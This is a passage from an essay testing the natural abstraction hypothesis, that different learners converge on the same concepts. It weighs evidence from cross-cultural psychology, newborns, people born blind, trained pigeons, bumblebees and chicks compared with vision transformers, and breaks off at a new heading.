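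Narrow samples can also limit the questions researchers ask. Psychologists have often divided everyday knowledge into folk physics, folk psychology and folk biology. According to *Perspectives on culture and concepts* (2015), cultural studies have begun to question these divisions and to propose others, such as folk ecology. Researchers who test how people in another society classify animals may overlook that these people organize their knowledge around the relations between animals, plants and places.

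The Müller-Lyer illusion is a famous example of cultural variation in perception. It uses two lines of the same length, one ending in arrowheads and the other in fins that open outward. Most Westerners see the second line as longer. In the 1960s Marshall Segall, Donald Campbell and Melville Herskovits compared people from a range of societies and found that Americans were among the most susceptible, while San foragers in the Kalahari were hardly affected. One explanation was that people who grow up among rectangular buildings learn to see such fins as the corners of rooms.

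In 2025 Dorsa Amir and Chaz Firestone argued that researchers had overstated the role of culture in the Müller-Lyer illusion. Some animals are subject to the illusion, it works without straight lines or corners, and people can experience it by touch. They also found the cross-cultural results less consistent than usually reported. Their argument counts heavily against the idea that carpentry creates the illusion, though a universal tendency can still vary in strength. The dispute shows that striking differences between populations need as much checking as claims of agreement.

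People also differ in how they group things. When asked which two of a monkey, a panda and a banana belong together, a person can choose the monkey and the panda because both are animals, or the monkey and the banana because monkeys eat bananas. Li-Jun Ji, Zhiyong Zhang and Richard Nisbett reported in 2004 that Chinese participants were more likely than Americans to group by relationship rather than by kind. Researchers who tested only Americans could easily have mistaken grouping by kind for the human default.

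But the groups differ in which of two relations they find more relevant, not in what they think a monkey is. A person who pairs the monkey with the banana still knows that monkeys and pandas are animals, and could sort them that way if asked. Both relations may be available to everyone. This variation is only weak evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis, which allows learners to use different parts of a common stock of concepts. Finding peoples who could not learn each other's groupings at all would be much stronger evidence against it. Both groups were university students, so we can infer little from the comparison about people without formal schooling.

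### Two errors with different remedies

A category can look more universal than it is because researchers count inherited agreement as convergence or because their sample is too narrow to capture variation. These errors need different remedies. A family tree can show that 50 languages amount to one independent case, but it can't show what an unstudied people would have done. Adding participants from distant societies can reveal new variation, but if those societies inherited or borrowed a category from the same source, their agreement still doesn't show that anyone discovered it independently.

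A narrow sample doesn't always lead to a false conclusion. Linguists proposed many of the best-supported grammatical universals in the 1960s and 1970s, often from small samples dominated by Eurasian languages. Verkerk and colleagues found that neither the size nor the geographical bias of the original sample affected whether a claim survived retesting. This is reassuring about the patterns linguists noticed, but it isn't evidence about patterns they would have noticed if they had started with the languages of New Guinea.

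### Whether persistence counts as evidence

A defender of universal categories might object that inherited agreement still counts as evidence, because children have to learn a language anew in every generation. If 50 related languages have kept a distinction for 5,000 years, many generations of learners found it worth keeping. They might have dropped a distinction that was hard to learn or useless.

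This objection has some force, but people also preserve arbitrary things, such as the *d* in *deux* and *dos*. In terms of the two rates above, a trait may never disappear because languages favor it (high p) or because it rarely changes in either direction (low s). Researchers can't tell which from a family in which the trait never changed. They need to see some languages lose the trait and others gain it, and compare the rates. Recurrence is therefore better evidence than persistence, because if languages without a trait keep acquiring it in separate families, something other than the shared ancestor must be responsible.

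These patterns could still come from the mind, the world or the way languages change. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology, where several of Verkerk's colleagues work, treats such patterns as evidence about human processing and learning. But they can also arise historically, because prepositions often develop from verbs. If speakers put verbs before objects, a phrase like "give John" can gradually turn into "for John", and the new preposition will come before its noun because the old verb did. This can happen repeatedly even if no learner prefers matching orders. Verkerk and colleagues say that their analysis can't distinguish between such explanations.

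When languages agree on how to categorize things in the world, the things themselves may explain the agreement, but so may the brain all humans share, and even a perfect correction for linguistic ancestry would not separate the two influences. Artificial systems trained on the same human text also have a common source, so treating their agreement as independent evidence would repeat Galton's problem.

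The languages in these retests varied in ancestry, location and structure, but their speakers all had human brains and a need to communicate. Human learners arrive at some of the same patterns independently, though less often than simple counts suggest. This recurrence among humans doesn't show that a learner with a different kind of mind would arrive at the same patterns.

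## What a shared human brain explains, tested on newborns and people born blind

People everywhere have similar eyes, hands and brains, so their shared biology may explain why they agree about a category. If speakers of a hundred languages all distinguish animals from plants, for example, they may all do so because of a single fact about human biology.

Newborns and people born blind allow a more useful comparison, because they have a human brain but lack either experience or sight.

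### How little human agreement can prove

Suppose a category is either natural, so that many kinds of learner would find it, or a product of human biology. Someone with no evidence yet gives each explanation a probability of one half. She expects people everywhere to agree on the category with probability .95 if it is natural and .90 if it is a product of human biology. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) She then learns that people do agree. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the category is natural becomes:

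(.5 × .95) / (.5 × .95 + .5 × .90) ≈ .51

Agreement among all humans has raised her estimate from 50 percent to about 51, because both explanations predicted it almost equally well.

Next she finds out that a learner without human biology also has the category. She had given this an 80 percent chance if the category is natural and a 20 percent chance if it comes from human biology. Her estimate that the category is natural now rises to about 81 percent, so this one learner is much stronger evidence than all the people were.

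She would be badly wrong to treat a hundred cultures as a hundred independent cases and repeat the first step for each. Her estimate would reach 99.6 percent before she had looked at any learner without a human brain. This is Galton's problem again, with the ancestors of all living people as the common source.

The result also depends on her starting probability. If the brain supplies very few categories by itself, she should start by giving the biological explanation a probability much lower than one half. Experiments with newborns help show how much the brain supplies.

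### What newborns respond to

Babies can't say which things belong together, so researchers measure how long babies look at them. A baby who sees the same display repeatedly loses interest, and usually looks longer when something seems new.

Faces are the best-known case. In a 1991 study, Mark Johnson, John Morton and colleagues slowly moved simple drawings past babies in their first hour of life. The babies turned their eyes and heads further to follow a drawing of a face than one with the same features scrambled. However, Chiara Turati and colleagues later found that newborns also prefer patterns with more elements in the upper half, even ones that look nothing like a face. Babies may therefore be born preferring top-heavy patterns, which would draw their attention to faces even if they had no inborn category of faces.

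The evidence on objects has a similar history. In 1983 Philip Kellman and Elizabeth Spelke showed four-month-olds a rod that moved from side to side behind a block, with only its two ends visible. When they later saw rods without the block, the babies looked longer at two short rods than at one long rod, as if they had taken the two ends for a single object. Newborns tested by Alan Slater and colleagues instead looked longer at the complete rod. But in 2006 Eloisa Valenza and colleagues got newborns to see a single rod by using flickering motion, which suits their immature eyesight better. So newborns may be able to join the parts of an object, but only under favorable conditions.

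In a 2009 study by Véronique Izard and colleagues, newborns heard sequences of, for example, four or twelve syllables and looked longer at pictures with the same number of shapes. They did this when one number was three times the other, but not when it was twice as large. A general sense of amount could also explain this. Maria Dolores de Hevia and colleagues found in 2014 that newborns connect larger numbers with longer lines and longer sounds, so they may not yet distinguish number from other kinds of quantity.

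Newborns also seem sensitive to how animals move. Francesca Simion and colleagues reported in 2008 that two-day-olds looked longer at moving dots that traced a walking hen than at dots that moved at random. Understanding what agents want may take more experience. In 1998 Amanda Woodward showed babies about six months old a hand that repeatedly reached for one of two toys. The babies looked longer when the hand reached for the other toy than when it took a new path to the same toy, but they didn't respond this way to a rod. Jessica Sommerville and colleagues found the same response at three months only in babies who had first practiced picking up toys with Velcro mittens.

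Infant studies often have small samples, and some famous results have failed to replicate. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom reported that babies prefer a figure that helps another up a hill over one that pushes it down. When dozens of laboratories later repeated the test together, only about half of the babies chose the helper.

The brain probably directs babies toward faces, moving animals, coherent objects and differences in amount. These starting points are broad, and nobody has found newborns who put jars and bottles in separate categories. Biology is therefore a more serious rival explanation for agreement about objects and faces than for agreement about most everyday words. But an inborn category can also match a real division in the world. For example, objects hold together when they move, and a robot that picked things up would have to account for that.

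Color is a clearer example of agreement that may come from shared biology. Twomey, Roberts and colleagues (2021), in *What we talk about when we talk about colors*, note that color names vary widely across languages but color categories are remarkably consistent, and that shared color perception helps explain why. Wavelengths vary continuously, with no break between blue and green. Most people's eyes reduce every mixture of wavelengths to the responses of three kinds of receptor, so a mixture of red and green light can look the same as pure yellow light. An instrument that measures wavelengths would tell the two apart, and an artificial learner with such an instrument would have little reason to put them in one category unless it learned to do so from people.

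### Verbs of seeing and light

The philosopher John Locke thought that a blind person who learned that marigolds are yellow might take "yellow" for the name of a texture. Bedny, Koster-Hale and colleagues (2019), in *There's more to "sparkle" than meets the eye*, tested how well people born blind understand visual words. They asked 25 blind and 22 sighted adults to rate, from 1 to 7, how similar in meaning the two verbs in each of 2,041 pairs are. This took each person six to eight hours over several weeks. The researchers compared both groups' ratings with those of another 266 sighted people, who each rated some of the pairs online.

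For verbs of seeing, such as "peek" and "stare", the blind group's average ratings correlated with the online ratings at .81, and the sighted group's at .84. For verbs of light, such as "sparkle" and "glow", the correlations were .93 and .91. Both groups separated brief looks from long ones and arranged kinds of light by intensity and steadiness.

Averages again make people look more alike than they are. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement among individuals about the visual verbs was between .31 and .39 in both groups, so blind people's judgments varied about as much as sighted people's.

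Some of this knowledge may be easier to get without sight than it seems. A stare differs from a glance mainly in being longer and more intense, and listening closely differs from half hearing something in the same way. A flash of light, like a bang, is brief and intense. Once blind people knew that "stare" and "glance" both concern the eyes, they could understand much of the difference from their other senses.

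But blind people also know things about vision that have no obvious parallel in touch. *Contribution of first-person sensory experience to thinking about seeing* compared 18 blind and 18 sighted people. Both groups thought an observer could make out someone's hair color more easily than their eye color, though the blind participants' judgments about vision varied more. Bedny and colleagues describe a blind four-year-old whom Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied in the 1980s. She held out her hands when asked to look, but hid an object in her pocket when asked to keep it from her mother's sight. She evidently had one idea of looking for herself and another for sighted people, and could translate between them.

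### Which animals look alike

Color and animal appearance are harder tests than verbs. Earlier studies summarized by Bedny and colleagues found that blind people on average arrange colors much as sighted people do, with orange between red and yellow, but that some blind individuals' arrangements were far from the usual one.

In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (2019), Kim, Elli and Bedny gave 20 people born blind and 20 sighted people cards with the names of 30 animals, printed or in Braille. The participants sorted the cards by shape, by skin texture and by color, and described each pile. The researchers calculated how closely the two groups' piles matched and how easily sighted people could put each feature into words. The description score in the table is higher when people use few words and agree on them.

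| Feature | Correlation between blind and sighted groups | Sighted people's description score |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | .81 | .11 |
| Skin texture | .77 | .17 |
| Color | .35 | .47 |

The blind and sighted groups agreed more on broad kinds than on individual animals. Both separated birds from sea animals and judged elephants and rhinos to be larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted group consistently judged bears to be larger than cows. Individual sighted participants also matched their group's piles more closely than blind participants did, and the difference was clear for texture and color. A correlation of .81 between group averages can therefore hide a good deal of disagreement about particular animals.

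Later research found a similar pattern. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* reports that blind and sighted people share much of their knowledge but differ in its finer details, most of all for animals. *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* reports that the brains of people born blind responded distinctively to living things, but that their judgments of how similar two birds are differed noticeably from sighted people's. The brain may supply or readily develop the broad division between living things and other things without sight, while the finer details may depend on experience.

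### Inference from kinds or learning from speech

Kim and colleagues found that blind and sighted people agreed least about animals' color, although color was the easiest feature to describe. This is the opposite of what they predicted would happen if blind people learned an animal's appearance by remembering what others say about it. In that case, blind people should know most about the features that are easiest to describe.

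The researchers concluded that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from its kind and from where it lives. For example, they can infer that ostriches have feathers because ostriches are birds. Blind people's mistakes support this explanation. Half of the blind participants said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. Asked which of a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich has the most different shape, most sighted participants chose the parrot, while most blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Inference sometimes led to more accurate answers than sight did. More than half of the blind participants said that sharks have scales, as fish usually do, while most sighted participants said that they have skin. Sharks do have scales, but these are too fine to see easily.

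One weakness in the argument against learning from speech is that people may rarely mention a feature even when it is easy to describe. Sighted people don't need to tell each other that elephants are gray, and they are more likely to mention an elephant's color when it is unusual. For this reason, Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) argued in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition* that sighted people's speech does little to teach blind people the typical colors of animals. If so, blind people's poor knowledge of animal colors doesn't show that they ignore descriptions, because they may have heard very few useful ones.

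Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan raised another possibility in *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge* by testing word embeddings from programs with no built-in rules for inference. The embeddings partly reproduced how people group animals, and their similarity scores for words such as "twinkle" and "flare" correlated at .63 with blind people's judgments and .59 with sighted people's. The embeddings also recovered much of how animals are classified into kinds, so even the knowledge from which blind people make inferences could come from speech.

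In their reply, *Inference is key to learning appearance from language*, Kim, Elli and Bedny agreed that language is probably a key source of knowledge about appearance, but disputed how people use it. Blind and sighted people had more in common with each other than either had with the program, which made mistakes that people never make, such as attributing feathers to goldfish. Such programs were simple, so their mistakes show only that this way of learning from text falls short of what people do.

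Testing inference on its own requires a feature that people seldom mention. Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (2025), asked 19 blind and 59 sighted people how many colors objects are likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual, or fruit candies and painkillers. Both groups estimated more colors for objects whose purpose makes color useful. Individual blind participants' estimates correlated with those of a sighted reference group at .59 on average, compared with .72 for individual sighted participants. Blind people's estimates also closely followed other people's ratings of how much color helps each object serve its purpose.

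An earlier study, *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021), supports the same conclusion. Blind adults were less likely than sighted adults to know that bananas are yellow, but both groups expected two strawberries to be more likely than two cars to have the same color. This is easy to infer from knowing that a plant's biology determines the color of a strawberry, while a manufacturer or buyer chooses the color of a car.

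The color estimates don't rule out learning from patterns in text, though. Hauptman and colleagues gave the same task to a text-only version of GPT-4 that is now several generations old. Its estimates also followed the objects' purposes, and correlated with both blind and sighted people's at .5 on average. Within pairs, the differences between its estimates correlated with those of blind people (.60) but not significantly with those of sighted people (.23). GPT-4 explained one answer by mentioning the manuals "I've seen", so a learner's explanation may reveal little about how it reached its answer.

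People born blind are more likely to have learned a color association from speech when they can't infer it from an object's kind or purpose. Many of them associate red with hot and blue with cold, and Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2025), in *Learning about color from language*, found such associations in the statistics of text. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that blind people also judge red to be heavier than yellow, but less strongly than sighted people do. Speech may therefore pass on the association, and sight may strengthen it.

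Blind people's knowledge partly fits the natural abstraction hypothesis. People can tell that an animal is a bird from its song, its feathers or its flight alone, much as Wentworth and Lorell's redundancy condition requires, and knowing that it is a bird helps them predict its shape. An animal's kind is a much poorer guide to its color, since swans, sheep and polar bears are all white. Blind and sighted people agreed most about the features that an animal's kind predicts, as we would expect if kinds summarize information available through several senses.

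However, blind participants grew up among sighted people and learned the names of animal kinds from them. No known community consists entirely of people born blind, with a language developed without sight. The comparisons also don't hold language entirely constant, since *Comparing language input* found that blind children hear as much speech as sighted children, but in longer utterances and with more talk of the past, the future and imagined events. The studies show that people can acquire a shared concept through a different sense, but not that they would have discovered it without help.

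### Whether evolution learned from the world

Defenders of the natural abstraction hypothesis can reply that the world shaped the brain's biases through millions of years of evolution. Animals that mistook a cliff for a path left fewer descendants, so agreement that comes from the brain may still reflect how the world is.

The psychologist Donald Hoffman denies that this makes our perceptions accurate. Natural selection favors whatever helps an animal survive and reproduce, and he and his colleagues have argued from simulations and mathematics that perceptions tuned to fitness will usually drive accurate ones to extinction. An invented example shows how this could happen. Pools contain one, two, three, four or five units of salt, all equally common, and are worth 0, 5, 10, 5 and 0 respectively to an animal that needs a moderate amount. The animal can sort pools into only two categories. If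 it separates the two lowest salt levels from the other three, the better category is worth 5 on average. If it separates the three middle levels from the two extremes, the better category is worth about 6.7. Selection will favor the second division, although it puts the freshest pools in the same category as the saltiest.

The philosopher Manolo Martínez replied that Hoffman's argument works only for animals that respond to the world through very simple cues. An animal that combines several sources of information to work out what is useful does better with an accurate picture of the world. If the animal at the pools sometimes needs a lot of salt and sometimes almost none, the set of "good" pools keeps changing, but an animal that registers the amount of salt can find the right pool each time. Other critics object that Hoffman's argument undermines itself, because people learned about evolution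 through the senses he calls unreliable. Hoffman answers that he relies only on the abstract logic of selection.

Martínez's reply seems stronger for people, who use the same perceptions for many purposes. But it still doesn't make human agreement good evidence about learners in general. Even if evolution did build facts about the world into the human brain, that brain comes from one lineage with one history of needs. Comparing species with very different brains would be a better test.

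### Why disagreement counts for more

Human disagreement can be more informative than human agreement. In the invented example, people agree on a natural category with probability .95 and on a biological one with probability .90, so they disagree with probabilities of .05 and .10. Agreement raised the estimate that the category is natural from 50 percent to 51, whereas disagreement would have lowered it to 33.

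The reason doesn't depend on the exact numbers. People have the same senses, similar bodies and many of the same needs, which should help them settle on the same concept. If they still don't, there is even less reason to expect a machine that shares none of these to settle on any one of their concepts.

This asymmetry disappears if learners choose from a common menu of concepts, as the "useful" version of the hypothesis allows. Two peoples could then use different concepts that are both natural. Suppose this raises the chance of disagreement about a natural category from .05 to .10, the same as for a biological one. Neither agreement nor disagreement would then be evidence about whether the category is natural. So a defender of the hypothesis can't use the menu to excuse human disagreement and still cite human agreement as support. Showing that there is a common menu would take other evidence,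 such as evidence that each people readily learns the other's concept and finds it useful for prediction.

Newborns and adults differed in experience, and blind and sighted people differed in one sense. All of them had human brains, and the blind and sighted adults also shared a language and culture. Learners with this much in common can reach many of the same concepts without the same senses, but their agreement is little evidence about learners that have neither a human brain nor human teachers.

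## Animals taught to sort pictures and objects into human categories

Pigeons are good subjects for testing whether a learner with a different brain can acquire human categories. They see well, but they have small brains and no language, and their ancestors separated from ours more than 300 million years ago. Since the 1960s, pigeons in dozens of experiments have learned to sort photographs of everyday things much as people do, and they learn these categories faster than random groupings. But most of the experiments used clear examples, so they show more about which things look alike to pigeons than about where pigeons would draw a category's boundary.

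### People, trees and puddles

Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland published the first of these experiments in 1964, and Herrnstein describes it in *Biology Can Use Trained Animals*. A hungry pigeon stood in a box with a screen, a key to peck and a feeder. Each photograph stayed on the screen for about a minute. If it showed a person or any part of one, pecking the key sometimes produced food. Otherwise, pecking produced no food and could keep the picture on the screen for longer. The food came irregularly, so the pigeon couldn't rely mainly on its arrival to tell which pictures contained people. Each session included about 40 pictures with people and about 40 without, in random order.

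The photographs came from all over the world, and the people in them could be near or far, partly hidden or facing away. Within a few weeks, the pigeons pecked rapidly at pictures with people and slowly or not at all at the others, even when the pictures were new to them. Many of their mistakes made sense to human observers. They missed people who were distant or hard to make out, and sometimes pecked at goats, distant telephone poles, cars and bicycles. Cars don't look like people but often appear with them, so the birds may have learned what accompanies people as well as what people look like.

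Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable (1976), in *Natural Concepts in Pigeons*, trained eleven pigeons on three other categories: trees, water and one particular woman. Some of the pictures without the target were difficult, such as those of a stalk of celery in the tree experiment, shiny cellophane bags in the water experiment, and the woman's husband wearing her scarf.

The researchers scored the birds on sessions that contained only new pictures. The score estimates the chance that a pigeon pecks faster at a random picture with the target than at a random picture without it, so guessing gives .50 and perfect sorting gives 1. The average was .85 for trees, .79 for water and .79 for the woman. The researchers also chose 80 new pictures that they themselves found hard, and nine of the eleven birds scored close to chance on them. The pigeons tended to find the same pictures hard, but they all saw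 the pictures in the same order, so part of this agreement may have come from the birds growing less hungry during a session.

### Cats, flowers, cars and chairs

In 1976 the psychologist David Premack suggested that many animals can tell one category from everything else, but that only primates divide the world into many categories. Bhatt, Wasserman and colleagues (1988), in *Conceptual Behavior in Pigeons*, tested pigeons on four categories at once. The task resembles a parent pointing to pictures for a child to name. A pigeon saw a photograph of a cat, a flower, a car or a chair. Four keys around the screen each stood for one category, and the pigeon earned food by pecking the matching key. Guessing would be right 25 percent of the time.

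In one version, with ten training pictures in each category, the pigeons chose correctly for 81 percent of the training pictures and 64 percent of new ones, according to *Concept Learning in Animals* (Zentall, Wasserman and colleagues, 2008). They learned to classify cars and chairs as well as they did cats and flowers. Herrnstein and colleagues had considered whether pigeons' genes might somehow represent trees, water and people, which have long been important to pigeons, but a similar explanation could not account for a category of chairs.

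The lower score on new pictures suggests that the birds partly memorized the old ones. In another experiment, all the pigeons had the same number of trials each day, but some saw one picture from each category repeatedly while others saw several.

| Pictures in each category | Average days to learn | Correct on new pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 27% |
| 4 | 11 | 45% |
| 12 | 22 | 62% |

Pigeons that had seen only one cat learned fastest but barely did better than chance with new pictures. In *Categorization & Acquired Equivalence*, Urcuioli concludes that pigeons can see without training which things look alike, but have to learn which differences among them to ignore. Memory can't fully explain how pigeons sort pictures, because they reached 70 percent accuracy in an experiment with 2,000 pictures, none shown twice.

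### Real categories and pseudo-categories

Pigeons can learn many groupings that they would be unlikely to form by themselves. *Visual categories and concepts in the avian brain* lists examples such as telling Cubist paintings from Impressionist ones and benign breast tissue from malignant. A pigeon's success at sorting cats from chairs therefore doesn't prove that it would make that division by itself.

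In 1988, Wasserman, Kiedinger and Bhatt compared how pigeons learn true categories and "pseudo-categories". One group had to peck a different key for each category of picture, which were cats, flowers, cars and chairs. A second group saw the same pictures, but these were assigned to keys arbitrarily, with equal numbers from each category on every key. Either group could succeed by memorizing every picture, but the resemblance between one cat and another could help only the first group and would mislead the second. Zentall and colleagues report that after about 40 days of training, the first group was right 79 percent of the time and the second 44 percent.

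The pigeons also grouped pictures by kind when the task didn't require it. In a related task, half the cat pictures were assigned to one key and half to another, and the flower pictures were split between the other two keys. Recognizing a picture as a cat or a flower narrowed the choice to two keys, so a bird had to memorize individual pictures to be right more than half the time. When the pigeons chose a wrong key, they chose the other key for the same category 56 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. Soto and Wasserman (2014) report in *Mechanisms of object recognition* that the birds learned to sort by category first and to identify individual pictures only later.

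Astley and Wasserman found the same tendency in 1992 with a different task. They rewarded pigeons with food for pecking at 12 pictures from one category, such as people, but never for pecking at 48 other pictures, which were 12 more of people and 12 each of flowers, cars and chairs. On average, 43 percent of the mistaken pecks were at pictures from the same category as the rewarded ones, compared with the 25 percent expected by chance.

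The pseudo-category experiment shows that cats look more alike to pigeons than a random mix of cats, cars and chairs does, but not that *cat* is the grouping they would find easiest. The same pictures might also be easy to learn if the researchers grouped them by background color or by how much of the frame the object filled.

Some evidence suggests that pigeons see similarities that cut across human categories. Lazareva (2010) measured how similar four categories seemed to pigeons and found that they paired cars with people and chairs with flowers. People would more readily group people with flowers as natural things, and cars with chairs as manufactured ones. Pigeons can learn this human division too. But Soto and Wasserman report that when pigeons are trained on both broad and narrow categories, they learn a broad one faster only if the kinds of thing it contains look alike to them. Urcuioli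 notes that pigeons treat even a simple light as a different stimulus when it appears on a different key.

### Scraps of color and texture

A pigeon could pass these tests without representing a person or a tree. If photographs of people contain more skin-colored patches than other photographs do, a bird that pecked at such patches would also do well on new pictures. In 1988 D'Amato and Van Sant found that capuchin monkeys trained to pick out pictures with people in them also tended to choose pictures with reddish patches, such as one of a slice of watermelon. *Contextual Congruency Effect in Natural Scene Categorization* notes more generally that members of such categories look so similar that an animal may need no abstraction to sort them.

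Herrnstein and colleagues argued that no single feature could explain their results. The trees in their pictures weren't always green, leafy, upright or branching, and the celery was green and leafy without being a tree. They thought pigeons respond to clusters of features, none of which is necessary or sufficient, much as members of a family look alike without all having the same nose.

This argument rules out a single reliable clue, but a bird could still combine several unreliable ones. Suppose a patch of fine green texture appears in 70 percent of pictures with trees and 30 percent of those without. A bird that relied on this clue alone would be right 70 percent of the time. If it had seven such clues, all independent, and went with the majority, it would be right about 87 percent of the time. It could do this without representing a tree as an object with a trunk and branches.

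Later experiments suggest that pigeons rely heavily on such clues. When researchers cut photographs of people into small pieces and shuffled them, the pigeons' choices depended more on local features than on the arrangement of the whole figure. Color also mattered to some birds. Those rewarded with food for pecking at pictures of people could sort new pictures in shades of gray, but those rewarded for pecking at pictures without people could not. Cook, Wright and Drachman (2013) likewise think that pigeons probably reduce complex sets of pictures to a few visual features or dimensions.

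At least some pigeons trained to sort pictures by whether they contain people learn about the people and not only the backgrounds. Soto and Wasserman describe a test that showed people against backgrounds that had previously signaled the opposite outcome. Birds that had been trained with food to peck at pictures of people still pecked. Birds trained to peck at pictures without people showed no clear preference, so what a pigeon learns about a category also depends on which pictures earn it food.

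Features alone don't help with a task that depends on how parts relate. People see at a glance whether a dot lies inside a closed curve, but pigeons failed to learn to tell the difference from 80 pictures in 49 sessions. They succeeded after researchers colored the inside of each curve red and then gradually darkened it, but their ability to sort new curves was limited.

Animals that sort pictures by local features can still converge with humans. The features of a person occur together in the world, as do those of a cat or a dog, so a pigeon that looks for patches of skin and clothing will agree with a human about nearly all ordinary photographs. They would disagree about a photograph whose pieces had been shuffled. A person might say that it no longer shows anybody, while the pigeon might respond as it did before.

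### How far simple associations go

Turner and Wasserman (2023), in *The pigeon as a machine*, tested whether pigeons need anything more than learned associations to master difficult categories. They used striped patches that varied in stripe width and tilt. In some tasks, one feature determined the category (for instance, narrow stripes always belonged to category A). In others, the category depended on width and tilt together, so a simple rule about either one was not enough. People learn the first kind of task much faster, apparently because they can look for a rule, but pigeons learn both kinds equally fast.

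The researchers compared the pigeons with a computer model that works in three steps:

- A patch activates a small region on a map of all possible widths and tilts, so that similar patches activate overlapping regions.
- The model adds up the links from that region to each category and chooses a category from the totals.
- After feedback, it adjusts the links to reduce the error.

When a pigeon reached 85 percent accuracy, the researchers changed the boundary between the categories. The pigeons remained accurate on patches that kept their old category, but began near chance on patches in a new part of the map and far below chance on patches that had switched category. An animal that had worked out the new rule should have improved on all the patches at once. The model produced the same pattern as the pigeons. It also fitted their learning in three other tasks, including one in which the categories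 formed two concentric rings on the map.

The close fit shows that pigeons could learn these tasks through associations, though they may use other processes too. The researchers also built the map from width and tilt, so the model doesn't explain how a pigeon would place a photograph of a cat on a map of its own. The result is mixed evidence for convergence. A learner evidently needs no rules or language to acquire complicated categories, but if it can learn concentric rings as well as cats, its boundaries may follow whatever the trainer rewards.

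A concept should also support inferences. In 1984 the psychologist Stephen Lea proposed that an animal has a concept only if what it learns about some members of a category extends to the rest. In *Secondary generalization and categorization in pigeons*, Bhatt and Wasserman taught pigeons new responses to some of the pictures they had already learned to sort, then showed them the other 44. The birds mostly gave their old responses to these, so they failed Lea's test. Other pigeons have passed similar tests. But Soto and Wasserman report that new learning can spread even among pictures that look nothing alike, if the birds have already learned to give them the same response. Pigeons that pass may therefore be extending what they learn across a group that the trainer created.

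### One shape known through two senses

An animal can't be relying on a patch of color if it recognizes an object through a sense it hasn't used on that object before. In 2020 Cwyn Solvi and colleagues trained bumblebees to tell cubes from spheres by putting sugar water in only one of the two shapes. Some bees learned by touch in the dark, while others learned by sight, with a barrier that kept them from touching the objects. Both groups could then tell the shapes apart using only the other sense.

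The elephantnose fish surrounds itself with a weak electric field and senses how nearby objects distort it. Sarah Schumacher and colleagues reported in 2016 that fish that had learned to distinguish two objects by sight could also do it in the dark with their electric sense, and that fish that had learned with their electric sense could do it by sight. Adam Pack and Louis Herman found in 1995 that a dolphin could inspect an object by echolocation alone and then pick it out by sight. Egyptian fruit bats can also transfer what they learn about objects between echolocation and vision.

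These results resemble the redundancy condition for a natural latent, because the bee can tell the shape from touch alone or sight alone. They are good evidence that very different senses can detect shape, since people and bees last shared an ancestor more than 500 million years ago.

When an animal recognizes by one sense an object it learned through another, this shows only that its senses feed into a common code. A bee's code for a sphere could be very different from a dolphin's. A bee that only had to tell cubes from spheres might also have relied on a single property, such as the presence of corners, without representing the whole shape. Even a shared code for shape would fall far short of shared concepts, because most human categories aren't defined by shape. A cup and a vase can have the same shape, for example, and chairs have many different shapes. The animals learned to associate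 one object with food, which doesn't require grouping it with others of its kind.

### Chicks and machines with the same view

Researchers can control nearly everything a newly hatched chick has seen, whereas a trained adult pigeon comes to an experiment with years of experience. In a 2013 study, Justin Wood raised chicks in chambers whose walls were screens. The only object in the chambers was a virtual one, shown from a limited range of angles. Chicks treat the first prominent object they see somewhat like a parent and try to stay near it. Wood's chicks later preferred this object to an unfamiliar one, even when the screens showed it from angles they had never seen.

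In 2023, Lalit Pandey, Samantha Wood and Justin Wood compared chicks with vision transformers, a common type of neural network for images. They built a virtual copy of the chamber and trained the networks on what an agent would see as it moved around inside. The networks learned without labels, by treating images that occurred close together in time as views of the same thing. They then solved the same recognition tasks as the chicks.

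This comparison of chicks and networks comes closer to a test of convergence than the pigeon experiments do, because no one taught either learner which views belonged together. It suggests that a fairly general way of learning is enough to link different views of one object, since an object's appearance changes smoothly as an observer moves. The chicks and networks performed similarly, but they could still represent the object differently. The networks' answers also had to be read by a separately trained classifier, whereas the chicks answered by moving toward a screen. Recognizing one object from many angles is easier than recognizing that many different objects are chairs.

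### Categories that no experimenter chose

Animals sometimes group pictures in ways they were not rewarded for. Zentall and colleagues describe a 1982 experiment in which rhesus monkeys moved a lever one way if two successive pictures were identical and another way if they differed. Their mistakes showed which pictures they found similar. The monkeys confused pieces of fruit with one another, human faces with monkey faces, and trees with flowers. In a 1985 experiment, a chimpanzee could keep a picture on a screen by touching a key repeatedly, and it did this mainly for pictures with people in them. Both results fit human categories, though the researchers had chosen the pictures, and a laboratory chimpanzee has particular reasons to be interested in people.

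Alarm calls are better evidence because the animals also choose when to make them. Vervet monkeys in East Africa make different calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. In 1980 Robert Seyfarth, Dorothy Cheney and Peter Marler reported that when they played recordings of the calls with no predator around, the monkeys tended to run into trees after a leopard call, look up after an eagle call and look down after a snake call. Young vervets give eagle calls to many harmless birds and even to falling leaves, and they become more selective as they grow up.

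These categories resemble human ones, but their boundaries seem to depend on what a monkey has to do. An eagle call, for example, could mean something like "danger from above". When Franziska Wegdell, Kurt Hammerschmidt and Julia Fischer flew a drone over green monkeys in Senegal, the monkeys produced calls much like the eagle calls of vervets, their East African relatives. Grouping a drone with an eagle makes sense for an animal that needs to watch the sky, though people wouldn't normally do so. The two species' calls are probably similar because of shared descent, not because each species developed them independently.

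Chickens, like some monkeys, have separate alarm calls for threats in the air and on the ground. Birds and monkeys must have developed these calls independently, and both have enemies that attack from above. This is convergence without a human trainer, but it depends on the animals' needs as well as on the world. A machine without predators would have no need to divide the world this way, even if it could tell hawks from foxes on camera.

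### The missing shrubs

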